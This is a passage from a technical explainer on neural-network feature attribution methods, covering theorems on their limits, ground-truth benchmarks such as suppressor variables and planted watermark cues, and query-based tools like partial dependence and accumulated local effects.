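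Experiments on trained networks give better evidence about how attributions perform in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested attributions on two tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding a change to a feature that would move the output in the desired direction. The second was detecting whether a network responds to a spurious feature, one that it ought to ignore. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing, so the problem isn't limited to artificial functions designed to defeat the methods, like those in the proof.

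As an alternative, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends evaluating the model repeatedly at points near the input. It supports this with another theorem, not with the experiments. In a worked case, about 20,000 evaluations guarantee a sensitivity of more than 90%. Repetition helps because more evaluations are more likely to catch rare behaviour. If one nearby point in 1,000 shows the behaviour in question, 3,000 random evaluations have a 95% chance of including at least one such point.

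Exact Shapley values can take far more than twenty thousand evaluations, but narrow questions need far fewer. For example, a user of network A or B needs only two evaluations to find out whether the predicted risk rises when potassium goes from 5.0 to 5.1.

### Where the theorem stops

The gradient isn't a complete attribution method, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives correct answers about sufficiently small changes. Suppose the slope at x is s, and the slope changes by at most M per unit. Moving the feature by h then changes the output by s·h, with an error of at most M·h²/2. So the gradient correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls as long as the move is smaller than 2|s|/M.

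A larger move can change the output in the opposite direction from the one the slope predicts. The function 2 − (x − 1)² has a slope of 0.2 at x = 0.9, and M is 2, so the guarantee holds for moves smaller than 0.2. Raising x by 0.5 lowers the output from 1.99 to 1.84. A realistic change in income or blood pressure may well fall outside the guaranteed range, and the user usually doesn't know M.

The theorem also requires a rich class of models. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline average, so a user who knows the model is linear can divide by that distance to get the slope exactly. A user who knows that a one-feature model either always rises or always falls can tell which, provided that the baseline cases all lie on one side of x and the attribution isn't zero. Knowing only that the output is a probability doesn't help in the potassium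 example, because all four networks stay between 0% and 100%. Neural networks are generally flexible enough for the theorem to apply, but training may favour some functions over others, which is why the experiments matter.

Another requirement is that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input. With a single baseline of 4.9, the attribution is +1 for network A and −1 for network B, which correctly describes how each output changes as the input goes from 4.9 to 5.0. A user can therefore answer this question with a complete attribution by choosing a baseline that matches it, although with one feature this just means subtracting one output from another.

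The limit also concerns the attribution at a single input. In a one-feature model, the attributions at 5.0 and 5.1 contain the same baseline average, so subtracting one from the other cancels that average and leaves the change in the output. This is why plots of Shapley values over many cases can trace a curve when a model has no interactions.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether their theorem covers the conditional version of SHAP. When features are independent, the conditional version equals the marginal version, so the theorem applies. The one-feature proof applies too, since there are no other features to condition on. The unresolved case is correlated features, where the conditional version can credit a feature the model ignores and so isn't linear in the sense the theorem requires.

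LRP falls outside the theorem for two reasons. The theorem assumes that the function, the baseline and the input together determine the attribution, whereas LRP also depends on how the network computes the function. LRP's attributions also sum to the output itself, at least approximately, and not to a difference from a baseline average. However, this doesn't mean that LRP can answer the user's question. Consider two networks with one input:

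- Network E: ReLU(x)
- Network F: 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 2, networks E and F both output 2, but the slope is 1 in E and −1 in F. The two hidden units in F contribute 6 and −4. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 drops the −4 and passes all the relevance through the first unit, so x gets an attribution of 2, the same as in E. By the same argument as before, no test that uses only this attribution can distinguish the two networks better than guessing.

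LRP-0 does distinguish networks E and F. It equals gradient times input, so it gives 2 for E and −2 for F, and dividing by the feature's value recovers the slopes. LRP-0 therefore shares the gradient's guarantee for small changes, except when that value is 0. The rules used to produce an LRP heatmap determine whether it contains information about local behaviour.

### Recourse and robustness

Even a method that can use any information about the model faces another limit when people use attributions for recourse. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if moving in the direction of the attribution can achieve a person's goal whenever some change within their reach would do so. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes the attribution jump. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for almost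 any definition of the goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both of these reasonable demands.

The function x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 3 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. If x is above 0.25, only moving right works, so the attribution must be positive. If x is below −0.25, only moving left works, so it must be negative. A robust attribution can't jump from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. At that point the person could succeed by moving either way, but an attribution of zero gives them no direction.

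The same conflict occurs with the absolute value of x, which a network with two ReLU units can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It affects every method that returns a single list of numbers for each input, including LRP, but methods fail in different ways. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives 2x for the function x². This is robust, but it is zero at x = 0 and so provides no recourse there. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse if any is within reach, but they can change abruptly between nearby inputs. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, every direction out from the centre is equally short, and two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, even if they are close together.

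Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods assigned 0 to every pixel, SHAP assigned a tiny negative number, and a version of LIME with hand-marked regions assigned a large positive number. Following any of these attributions would have left the decision unchanged, although darkening the background could have reversed it.

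The two demands are compatible when the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each rejected person then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as the person's features change. Linear classifiers accept a convex set of inputs, but most flexible models don't.

Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority where the demands conflict. They also suggest returning several directions instead of one, although such an explanation is no longer an attribution in the usual sense. At x = 0 in the example, the person would learn that both directions work, which is true and more useful than a zero.

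### Rankings of correlated features

Retraining causes a further problem, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about global rankings, which order features by importance over many cases, for example by the average size of their SHAP values. They consider three properties:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, the ranking places it higher.
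- **Stable:** the same fixed ranking applies to every model in the class.
- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP, which concerns sums.

The theorem is that no ranking has all three if the class of models has the Rashomon property. A class has this property if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model in the class gives the first feature a larger attribution than the second, and another does the reverse. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

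Suppose x1 and x2 have nearly equal values in every case. The models 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 then make nearly the same predictions, but x1 matters more in the first and x2 in the second. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

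That completes the proof, which is simple and doesn't involve correlation. Caraker and colleagues formalized it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. It is harder to determine when trained models have this property.

Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged. A random training procedure that treats the features alike is equally likely to produce either model, so either feature is equally likely to receive the larger attribution.

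Real features are rarely perfect substitutes, and a large enough difference in their effects determines their order. The paper doesn't make clear how large the difference must be. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, it reports that the order flipped in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and in none in another.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. *Signal or noise?* found similar instability in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. It compared attribution maps from models that differed only in their random seeds. All the models performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52.

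Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. It trains many models with different random seeds, averages their attributions, and reports a tie when the average doesn't clearly separate two features. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. Some pairs need more models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, the flip rate was still 29.8% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50.

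Resampling the data used to calculate SHAP values for a single model left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 18.8%, because the disagreement is between models. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) presents tests that guarantee, with high probability, that the top ranks are not an accident of random sampling in the calculation. Retraining can still change a ranking that passes these tests, because it produces a different model.

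Averaging also changes the question from what one model relies on to what the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose a lender must tell a rejected applicant the main reason for the decision, and income is strongly correlated with the ratio of debt to income. Attributions for a single model might rank either one first, depending on the random seed, whereas DASH would report them as joint reasons. But the lender uses one particular network, which may rely almost entirely on income. For questions about a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the order is unstable.

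## How to test attributions against known answers

Attributions are hard to check because the user doesn't know how the network produces its output. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Judging a heatmap by eye doesn't solve it, because highlighted ears look like a sensible explanation for the label "cat" whether or not the network relied on them (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*). Another common check is to delete the highlighted features and measure how far the network's performance falls. This can show that one method found more influential features than another, but even the better method may have missed the most influential ones.

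A stronger test uses a case where the answer is already known. The easiest versions need only simulated data, so they are a good place to start. Later tests involve altering the user's own network, retraining it or recruiting people.

### Functions written in advance

Mamalakis and colleagues simulated a million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. They gave every grid point its own piecewise linear curve through zero and defined the output as the sum of the 458 curves. If the baseline is a map of zeros, each point's true contribution is the height of its curve. They then trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. On the remaining 100,000, it explained 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

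Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LRP-0 and occlusion (which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output) each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 did worse. It gave every feature the sign of the network's output, even in ocean regions that pushed the output the other way.

The plain gradient had a correlation of almost zero. This doesn't make it a bad method, because it computes slopes and was scored here against contributions.

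The correlation of 0.8 falls short of 1 because the network learned the function imperfectly. For a sum of one-feature curves, occlusion and integrated gradients return the height of each curve exactly, so with a perfect network both would have scored 1, apart from small numerical errors. A user can separate the method's errors from the network's by applying the method first to the written function and then to a network trained to imitate it.

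A bigger limitation is that the function is additive. Mamalakis and colleagues chose this form because it gives each feature an undisputed contribution. The product 2·x1·x2 equals 4 at (2, 1), but there is no undisputed way to divide that 4 between the two features. A high score on an additive benchmark therefore doesn't show how a method handles interactions.

Scores also depend on the details of the method. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) trained an image network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of a picture, so pixels in circles are evidence for "circles" and pixels in squares are evidence against. In two test pictures, LRP attributions correlated with this ground truth at only 0.1 to 0.2 when every layer used the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and at 0.5 to 0.6 with LRP-0. Using LRP-0 in the upper layers and the α =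 1, β = 0 rule in the convolutional layers raised the correlation to between 0.8 and 0.9, the highest of any method tested. A benchmark of LRP is therefore of little use unless it includes the rules the user plans to apply.

### The same prediction with four baselines

Even when the correct attribution is known, it is correct only for a particular baseline. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network on climate simulations to estimate the underlying global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. They used four baselines to explain the network's prediction of 15.4°C for the simulated year 2022.

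| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

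With a baseline of zeros, the attribution explains why the Earth is warmer than freezing, and much of it goes to the warm tropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, it explains why 2022 was warmer than that period, and the Himalayas become important. The Arctic warmed a great deal but received little attribution, perhaps because its temperature varies so much from year to year that the network learned not to rely on it.

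Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps when they shared a baseline. If one method had used a baseline of zeros and the other a baseline from 1850–1880, their maps would have differed greatly because of the baselines alone.

### The Lorenz-63 system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested attributions on Lorenz-63, a system with interactions. It is a set of three equations from 1963, derived from a simple model of convection, and a standard example of chaos. Its state circles within one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing region, a tiny change in the starting point can determine which lobe the state circles next.

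Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variables' variation. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true slope of each future variable with respect to each present one. They derived three reference answers from these slopes: the slopes themselves, the slopes multiplied by the current values, and the slopes averaged along a path from the system's mean state to its current state and multiplied by the distance between the two.

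The methods fell into three groups: the plain gradient agreed with the true slopes, gradient times input and LRP agreed with the slopes multiplied by the values, and integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed with the path average. When Higgs and colleagues compared the size of the attributions, methods in the two attribution groups had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own group's reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 was again the exception and fitted its group poorly.

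This is good evidence that the groups answer different questions, but much of the agreement follows from how the references are defined. The reference for gradient times input is the same formula with the true slopes in place of the network's, so a high score mainly shows that the network learned the right slopes. It can't show that the formula suits the user's purpose.

If LRP or Shapley values score low, either the method or the network could be wrong. Software calculates the network's slopes exactly, so a low score for the plain gradient can only be due to an error in the network.

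The study also found that agreement was worst inside the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes. Higgs and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts don't prove that a network has learned the true dynamics. Part of the pattern may come from how they measured agreement. In the crossing region, a few large slopes dominate the comparison, so errors in the small ones hardly affect the score.

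Passing such a test shows that the software works and that the method answers the question its formula defines, for functions similar to the one tested. If a user's network has strong interactions, the test function needs them too.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is a feature that doesn't predict the target by itself but helps a model use another feature that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model compares each patient's reading with the normal level for their age. Age then affects the model's output, although age alone doesn't predict the disease.

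*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a version with two features. The target z is either −1 or 1. The first feature is the target plus a disturbance, x1 = z + η, and the second is the disturbance alone, x2 = η. The model x1 − x2 recovers the target exactly.

For example, suppose that η is also −1 or 1, with equal chance and independently of z. A model given only x1 is right 75% of the time, because x1 is 0 in half of all cases and the model then has to guess. A model given only x2 is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A model given both is always right.

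The table shows attributions for two cases in which the target and the output are both 1. The baseline is 0 for both features, which is also their average.

| Method | Input (2, 1) | Input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Marginal Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP-0 | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

At (0, −1), three methods give all the credit to x2, which is unrelated to the target. Conditional Shapley values take the data into account but still give x2 half the credit, because neither feature is informative in this case unless the other is also known.

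Whether this is an error depends on the question. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several meanings of "irrelevant" that people often confuse, and x2 is irrelevant under some of them but not others.

| Question | Answer for x2 |
|---|---|
| Does the model's output change if x2 changes and x1 stays fixed? | Yes, with a slope of −1 |
| Does x2 alone carry information about the target? | No |
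| Does x2 add information about the target once x1 is known? | Yes |
| Do predictions get worse without x2? | Yes, accuracy falls from 100% to 75% |
| Would changing the disturbance in the real world change the target? | No |

The nonzero attribution therefore describes the model correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence that x2 is associated with the target or causes it.

Haufe and colleagues think this reading is almost unavoidable. They argue that the usual uses of attributions, such as finding faults in a model, making scientific discoveries and choosing treatments, all rely on the assumption that an important feature is associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and show that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and LRP all lack it. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, since Wilming and colleagues show that a suppressor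 can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Deletion tests don't help either, because removing x2 makes the predictions worse, so a method that highlights x2 scores well.

Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model "uses" x2 at all. If the disturbance changes in the real world, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits x2 and leaves x1 alone. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats altered records should count the effect of that edit, but a doctor who wants to know what happens as patients get older should not.

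A weakness of the association property is that it excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so the property forbids giving importance to either, even though together they determine the target completely. Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that looking at features one at a time misses such information.

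They instead propose changing the Shapley value using causal knowledge. In their example, a model predicts diabetes from a blood glucose reading and the carbohydrates in the patient's breakfast. A healthy person's glucose is 85 plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, with some noise, and diabetes adds 40. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who skipped breakfast, but also of a healthy person who ate 100 grams. The more a patient ate, the less a high reading is evidence of diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective.

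The proposed version, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if someone set the other features by hand instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose by hand breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. The calculation requires a causal diagram, which users often don't have.

Other remedies use only the data. Wilming and colleagues found that several measures based on the correlations between features give x2 exactly zero. One of these measures averages the model's output over all cases with the same value of x2. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes PatternLocal, which adjusts a local linear approximation of the network to reduce the credit that suppressors receive.

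If a method assigns zero attribution to suppressors, its nonzero attributions are better evidence that a feature is associated with the target. But a zero attribution no longer means that the function ignores the feature.

### Randomizing the network's weights

If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that knowledge. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn.

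Randomizing the upper layers changed the heatmaps from the plain gradient but barely changed those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Such a heatmap can't explain why the network chose one label over another, even if it outlines the object clearly. Sixt and colleagues found a similar problem in LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

Researchers soon used the test to rank methods by how much their heatmaps changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). They argued mainly that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so the units that were highly active before stay so and will probably still contribute most to the output. A correct attribution should then stay partly the same.

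A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units with activations of 10 and 0.1, and the output is a weighted sum of them. LRP-0 gives each unit a relevance score equal to its activation times its weight. If both weights are 1, the scores are 10 and 0.1. After randomization, the weights might be 0.5 and −1.2, which makes the scores 5 and −0.12. The first unit still dominates, correctly, because it contributes most to the new output. If both random weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the second unit gets the larger share less than 1% of the time.

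Binder and colleagues also showed that uninformative heatmaps can score very well. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would get a perfect score, because its heatmaps from before and after the model's weights were randomized would not be similar.

These objections invalidate the ranking, but not the original use of the test. If a heatmap doesn't change when the output does, it doesn't explain that output. Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights somehow. The plain gradient passes, but it had almost no correlation with the true contributions on the sea-temperature benchmark.

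### Artefacts in image classifiers and planted cues

The best-known success of attributions was finding a fault that nobody was looking for. Samek and Müller's *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a classifier that had won the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition. LRP heatmaps showed that it recognized boats by the water around them, trains by the rails and many horses by a copyright tag. Many of the horse photographs had such tags, but for years neither the organizers nor the participants had noticed the tags. LRP also showed that another model recognized aeroplanes partly by artefacts of the padding at the edges of the images.

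Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so the same researchers developed SpRAy, a method that sorts heatmaps into clusters. For the horse images, it found four clusters. The heatmaps in one highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two clusters highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

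Lapuschkin and colleagues, who reported the discovery in 2019, used heatmaps to decide where to look, then edited the pictures to confirm that the tag mattered. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse".

Success stories don't show how often attributions miss a fault or raise a false alarm, so researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They found the explanations they tested ineffective for users who didn't know what the cue was, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a network relied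 on a spurious cue when it didn't. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on spurious features support these findings.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues examined such false alarms without human participants in *Feature salience* (2026). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

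Only the networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. When the watermark no longer indicated the animal, this chance fell from 92% to 79% for the networks trained with the useful watermark, but stayed close to 89% for those trained with the useless one.

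The attributions hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution per pixel. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been useful in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any network, also highlighted the watermark.

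Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in a picture. In a further experiment that supports this conclusion, they reversed the colour code so that bright pixels had low values, which doesn't change what the picture shows. LRP-ε then gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. This makes sense for methods that roughly multiply a slope by the pixel's value, since bright pixels now had values close to zero.

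They therefore doubt that the horse heatmaps showed what the classifier had learned. This criticism is fair, because the heatmaps might have highlighted the tag regardless, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the edited pictures.

The study ignored the sign of the attributions, so it couldn't distinguish evidence for "dog" from evidence against it. The networks that had never seen a watermark also scored slightly lower when one appeared (87% instead of 90%), so the watermark evidently affected their outputs and some attribution to it was correct. The networks trained with the useless watermark are a clearer case, because their performance barely changed but the watermark still got about twice the average attribution.

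Finding a planted cue shows that a method can find cues of that kind in that kind of network. When the method highlights a suspicious feature in a new network, the user should check whether removing the feature changes the output, and whether adding it to other inputs does too. It also helps to compare the heatmap with one from a network that couldn't have learned to use the feature.

### Agreement between methods

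When no test with a known answer is available, users often run several methods and trust what they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied this practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then checked whether six methods, run on four datasets, chose the same top features and gave them the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed. When asked how they would resolve such conflicts, many data scientists relied on ad hoc rules, such as preferring a familiar method.

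Attribution methods can answer different questions, so Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing them unless they share a definition of irrelevance. The first step is therefore to give both methods the same output, baseline and reference data. If they still disagree, the features may interact, since methods that agree on additive functions can divide an interaction's effect among the features differently.

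Schuster and Boge argue that agreement between methods should increase our trust only if each method is reliable by itself, meaning that it gives consistent explanations in similar cases. Otherwise the methods may agree and all be wrong.

The earlier tests contain several examples. All five methods in the watermark study highlighted the useless watermark. Three methods gave the suppressor all the credit at (0, −1), which would mislead anyone who wanted to know about the target. In the Lorenz-63 study, gradient times input and LRP-ε correlated at 0.95, but they are nearly the same calculation on ReLU networks, so the second result adds almost no evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently, as an attribution and an edit to the input do.

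### Can people predict the model better?

Another way to test an explanation is to ask whether it helps people predict the model's outputs. The correct answers are known because the experimenter can run the model. Hase and Bansal did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), with models that classified text and tables of data. Participants predicted the model's outputs before and after studying five kinds of explanations. In another version, they predicted how the output would change when the input changed.

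LIME, the only standard attribution method among the five methods tested, helped people predict the model on tables of data. An explanation based on typical examples helped them predict the effect of changes. There was little clear evidence that the explanations helped in other cases. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, so asking users whether a heatmap is convincing is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model.

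An improvement in such a study shows that the explanation helped those people with that model and task, but the attributions could still be wrong. Random highlights also helped people in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, so the study should include a group that sees random explanations.

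## How to query a network about the shape of its function

Anyone who can run a trained network can test its functional form directly. Each evaluation at an input the investigator chooses is a query. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated queries for learning how a model behaves near one input, and queries can also trace the shape of an effect over a whole range. The procedure has four steps:

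1. Write down the candidate forms, such as "additive" or "multiplicative".
2. Find inputs at which the candidates predict different outputs.
3. Evaluate the network at those inputs.
4. Discard the candidates whose predictions fail. If several remain, look for inputs that separate them and repeat.

### Testing the three example functions

Suppose a network computes the additive function x1 + 2·x2, the product 2·x1·x2 or the minimum 4·min(x1, x2), and the investigator doesn't know which. To find out whether the features interact, the investigator calculates the interaction contrast:

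f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This is the Shapley interaction index for a baseline of (0, 0). It equals the effect of raising x1 from 0 to 2 when x2 is 1, minus the effect of the same change when x2 is 0.

| Query | Additive | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Contrast** | **0** | **4** | **4** |
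| (4, 1) | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The contrast is 0 for every additive function, including x1² + √x2, because each one-feature term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So the investigator doesn't need to know the two curves in advance. A contrast of 4 rules out the additive form. Doubling x1 to 4 then distinguishes the product from the minimum, because the product rises to 8 and the minimum stays at 4.

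A similar test checks whether f could be a function of x1 multiplied by a function of x2. If it is, f(1, 1)·f(2, 2) equals f(1, 2)·f(2, 1). Both sides are 16 for the product, but the minimum fails the test because its left side is 32 and its right side is 16.

A real network only approximates a formula, so the investigator should decide beforehand how large a deviation counts as a failure. If each output may be off by up to 0.1, the contrast may be off by up to 0.4. A contrast of 4 is then clear evidence against the additive form, but 0.3 is not.

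A candidate that fits every point tested may still be wrong. The function 4·x2·min(x1, 1) matches the minimum at all five points in the table, but at (1, 2) it outputs 8 and the minimum outputs 4. Once a single candidate remains, the investigator should compare its predictions with the network's outputs at many other inputs, preferably from real data.

### Response curves and their averages

Investigators often begin with a plot because they don't yet have precise candidates for the function's shape. The table lists the standard tools. In its formulas, z is the value of the feature under study, and c stands for the values of all the other features in one case.

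| Tool | What it computes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual response curve | f(z, c) for one case as z varies | How would this case's output change with the feature? |
| Partial dependence | The average of f(z, c) over all cases | What would the average output be if every case had the value z? |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | A running total of small changes, each averaged over cases near that value | How does the output change, on average, for cases that already have about this value? |
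| Second difference | f(z + h, c) − 2·f(z, c) + f(z − h, c) | Does the curve bend near z? |
| Interaction contrast | Four outputs, with two features at two values each | Does one feature's effect depend on the other? |

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) recommends plotting the model's response to a feature as a separate curve for each case. The curves are parallel if the feature doesn't interact with any other, and differ in shape if it does. Starting all the curves from the same height makes these differences easier to see. Plotting their slopes shows where the interaction occurs, because the slopes spread out there.

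Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves. For n cases, where cᵢ holds the other features of case i, the formula is

PD(z) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(z, cᵢ)

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists partial dependence and ALE plots among the most popular techniques for interpreting models. Like any average, partial dependence can hide an effect. Suppose the function is x1·x2, and x2 is −1 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. The individual curves for x1 are then −x1 and x1, which average to 0 everywhere. The partial dependence plot is therefore flat, although x1 affects the output in every case.

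Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern in data from a depression trial, where 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They trained a model based on decision trees to predict each patient's symptoms after 15 weeks. The average prediction was about the same for both treatments, but for individual patients, switching treatment changed the prediction by up to 3 points in either direction. Observed outcomes spanned little more than 30 points. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

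Averaging can also hide a threshold. If each patient's predicted risk jumps at a different potassium level, the average curve rises smoothly even though no individual curve does. An investigator looking for a threshold should examine the individual curves before the average.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Like the marginal version of SHAP, partial dependence evaluates the network on unrealistic inputs when features are correlated, so the curve depends on predictions far from real data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that methods of this kind give these predictions significant weight.

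Averaging only over cases where the feature's actual value is near z mixes the effects of correlated features. For example, if the function is x1 + x2² and x2 is nearly equal to x1, the resulting curve for x1 is approximately x1 + x1², even though the effect of x1 with x2 fixed is a straight line.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed ALE to avoid both problems. The investigator divides the feature's range into intervals with endpoints z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each case in an interval, the investigator evaluates the network at both endpoints, leaves the other features unchanged and records the difference. Averaging these differences within each interval and adding them up from left to right gives the curve:

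ALE(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) ] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to z, and the inner sum covers the nₖ cases in interval k. The constant shifts the curve so that its average is zero. For the function x1 + x2², the x2² terms cancel in each difference, so the curve for x1 is correctly a straight line. The method keeps the artificial inputs close to real cases, because it moves each case no further than the edge of its own interval.

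Apley tested this with 50 neural networks, each trained on 200 new cases in which x2 was nearly equal to x1. The target was x1 + x2² plus noise. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. This could happen even though the networks predicted well, because they had almost no training data away from the line x2 = x1.

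ALE is still an average, so it is flat for x1·x2 when x2 is −1 or 1 with equal chance, independently of x1. If x1 and x2 are instead positively correlated and both centred on zero, partial dependence is flat but ALE is U-shaped, because the slope in x1 equals x2, which tends to be negative when x1 is negative and positive when x1 is positive. Apley doesn't claim that either curve is right, and advises against interpreting single-feature curves alone when features interact strongly.

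ALE also needs fewer queries. For one feature, it evaluates the network twice per case, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence evaluates it once per case at every grid value. With 50 grid values per feature, partial dependence needs 25 times as many queries for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

### Bends and thresholds

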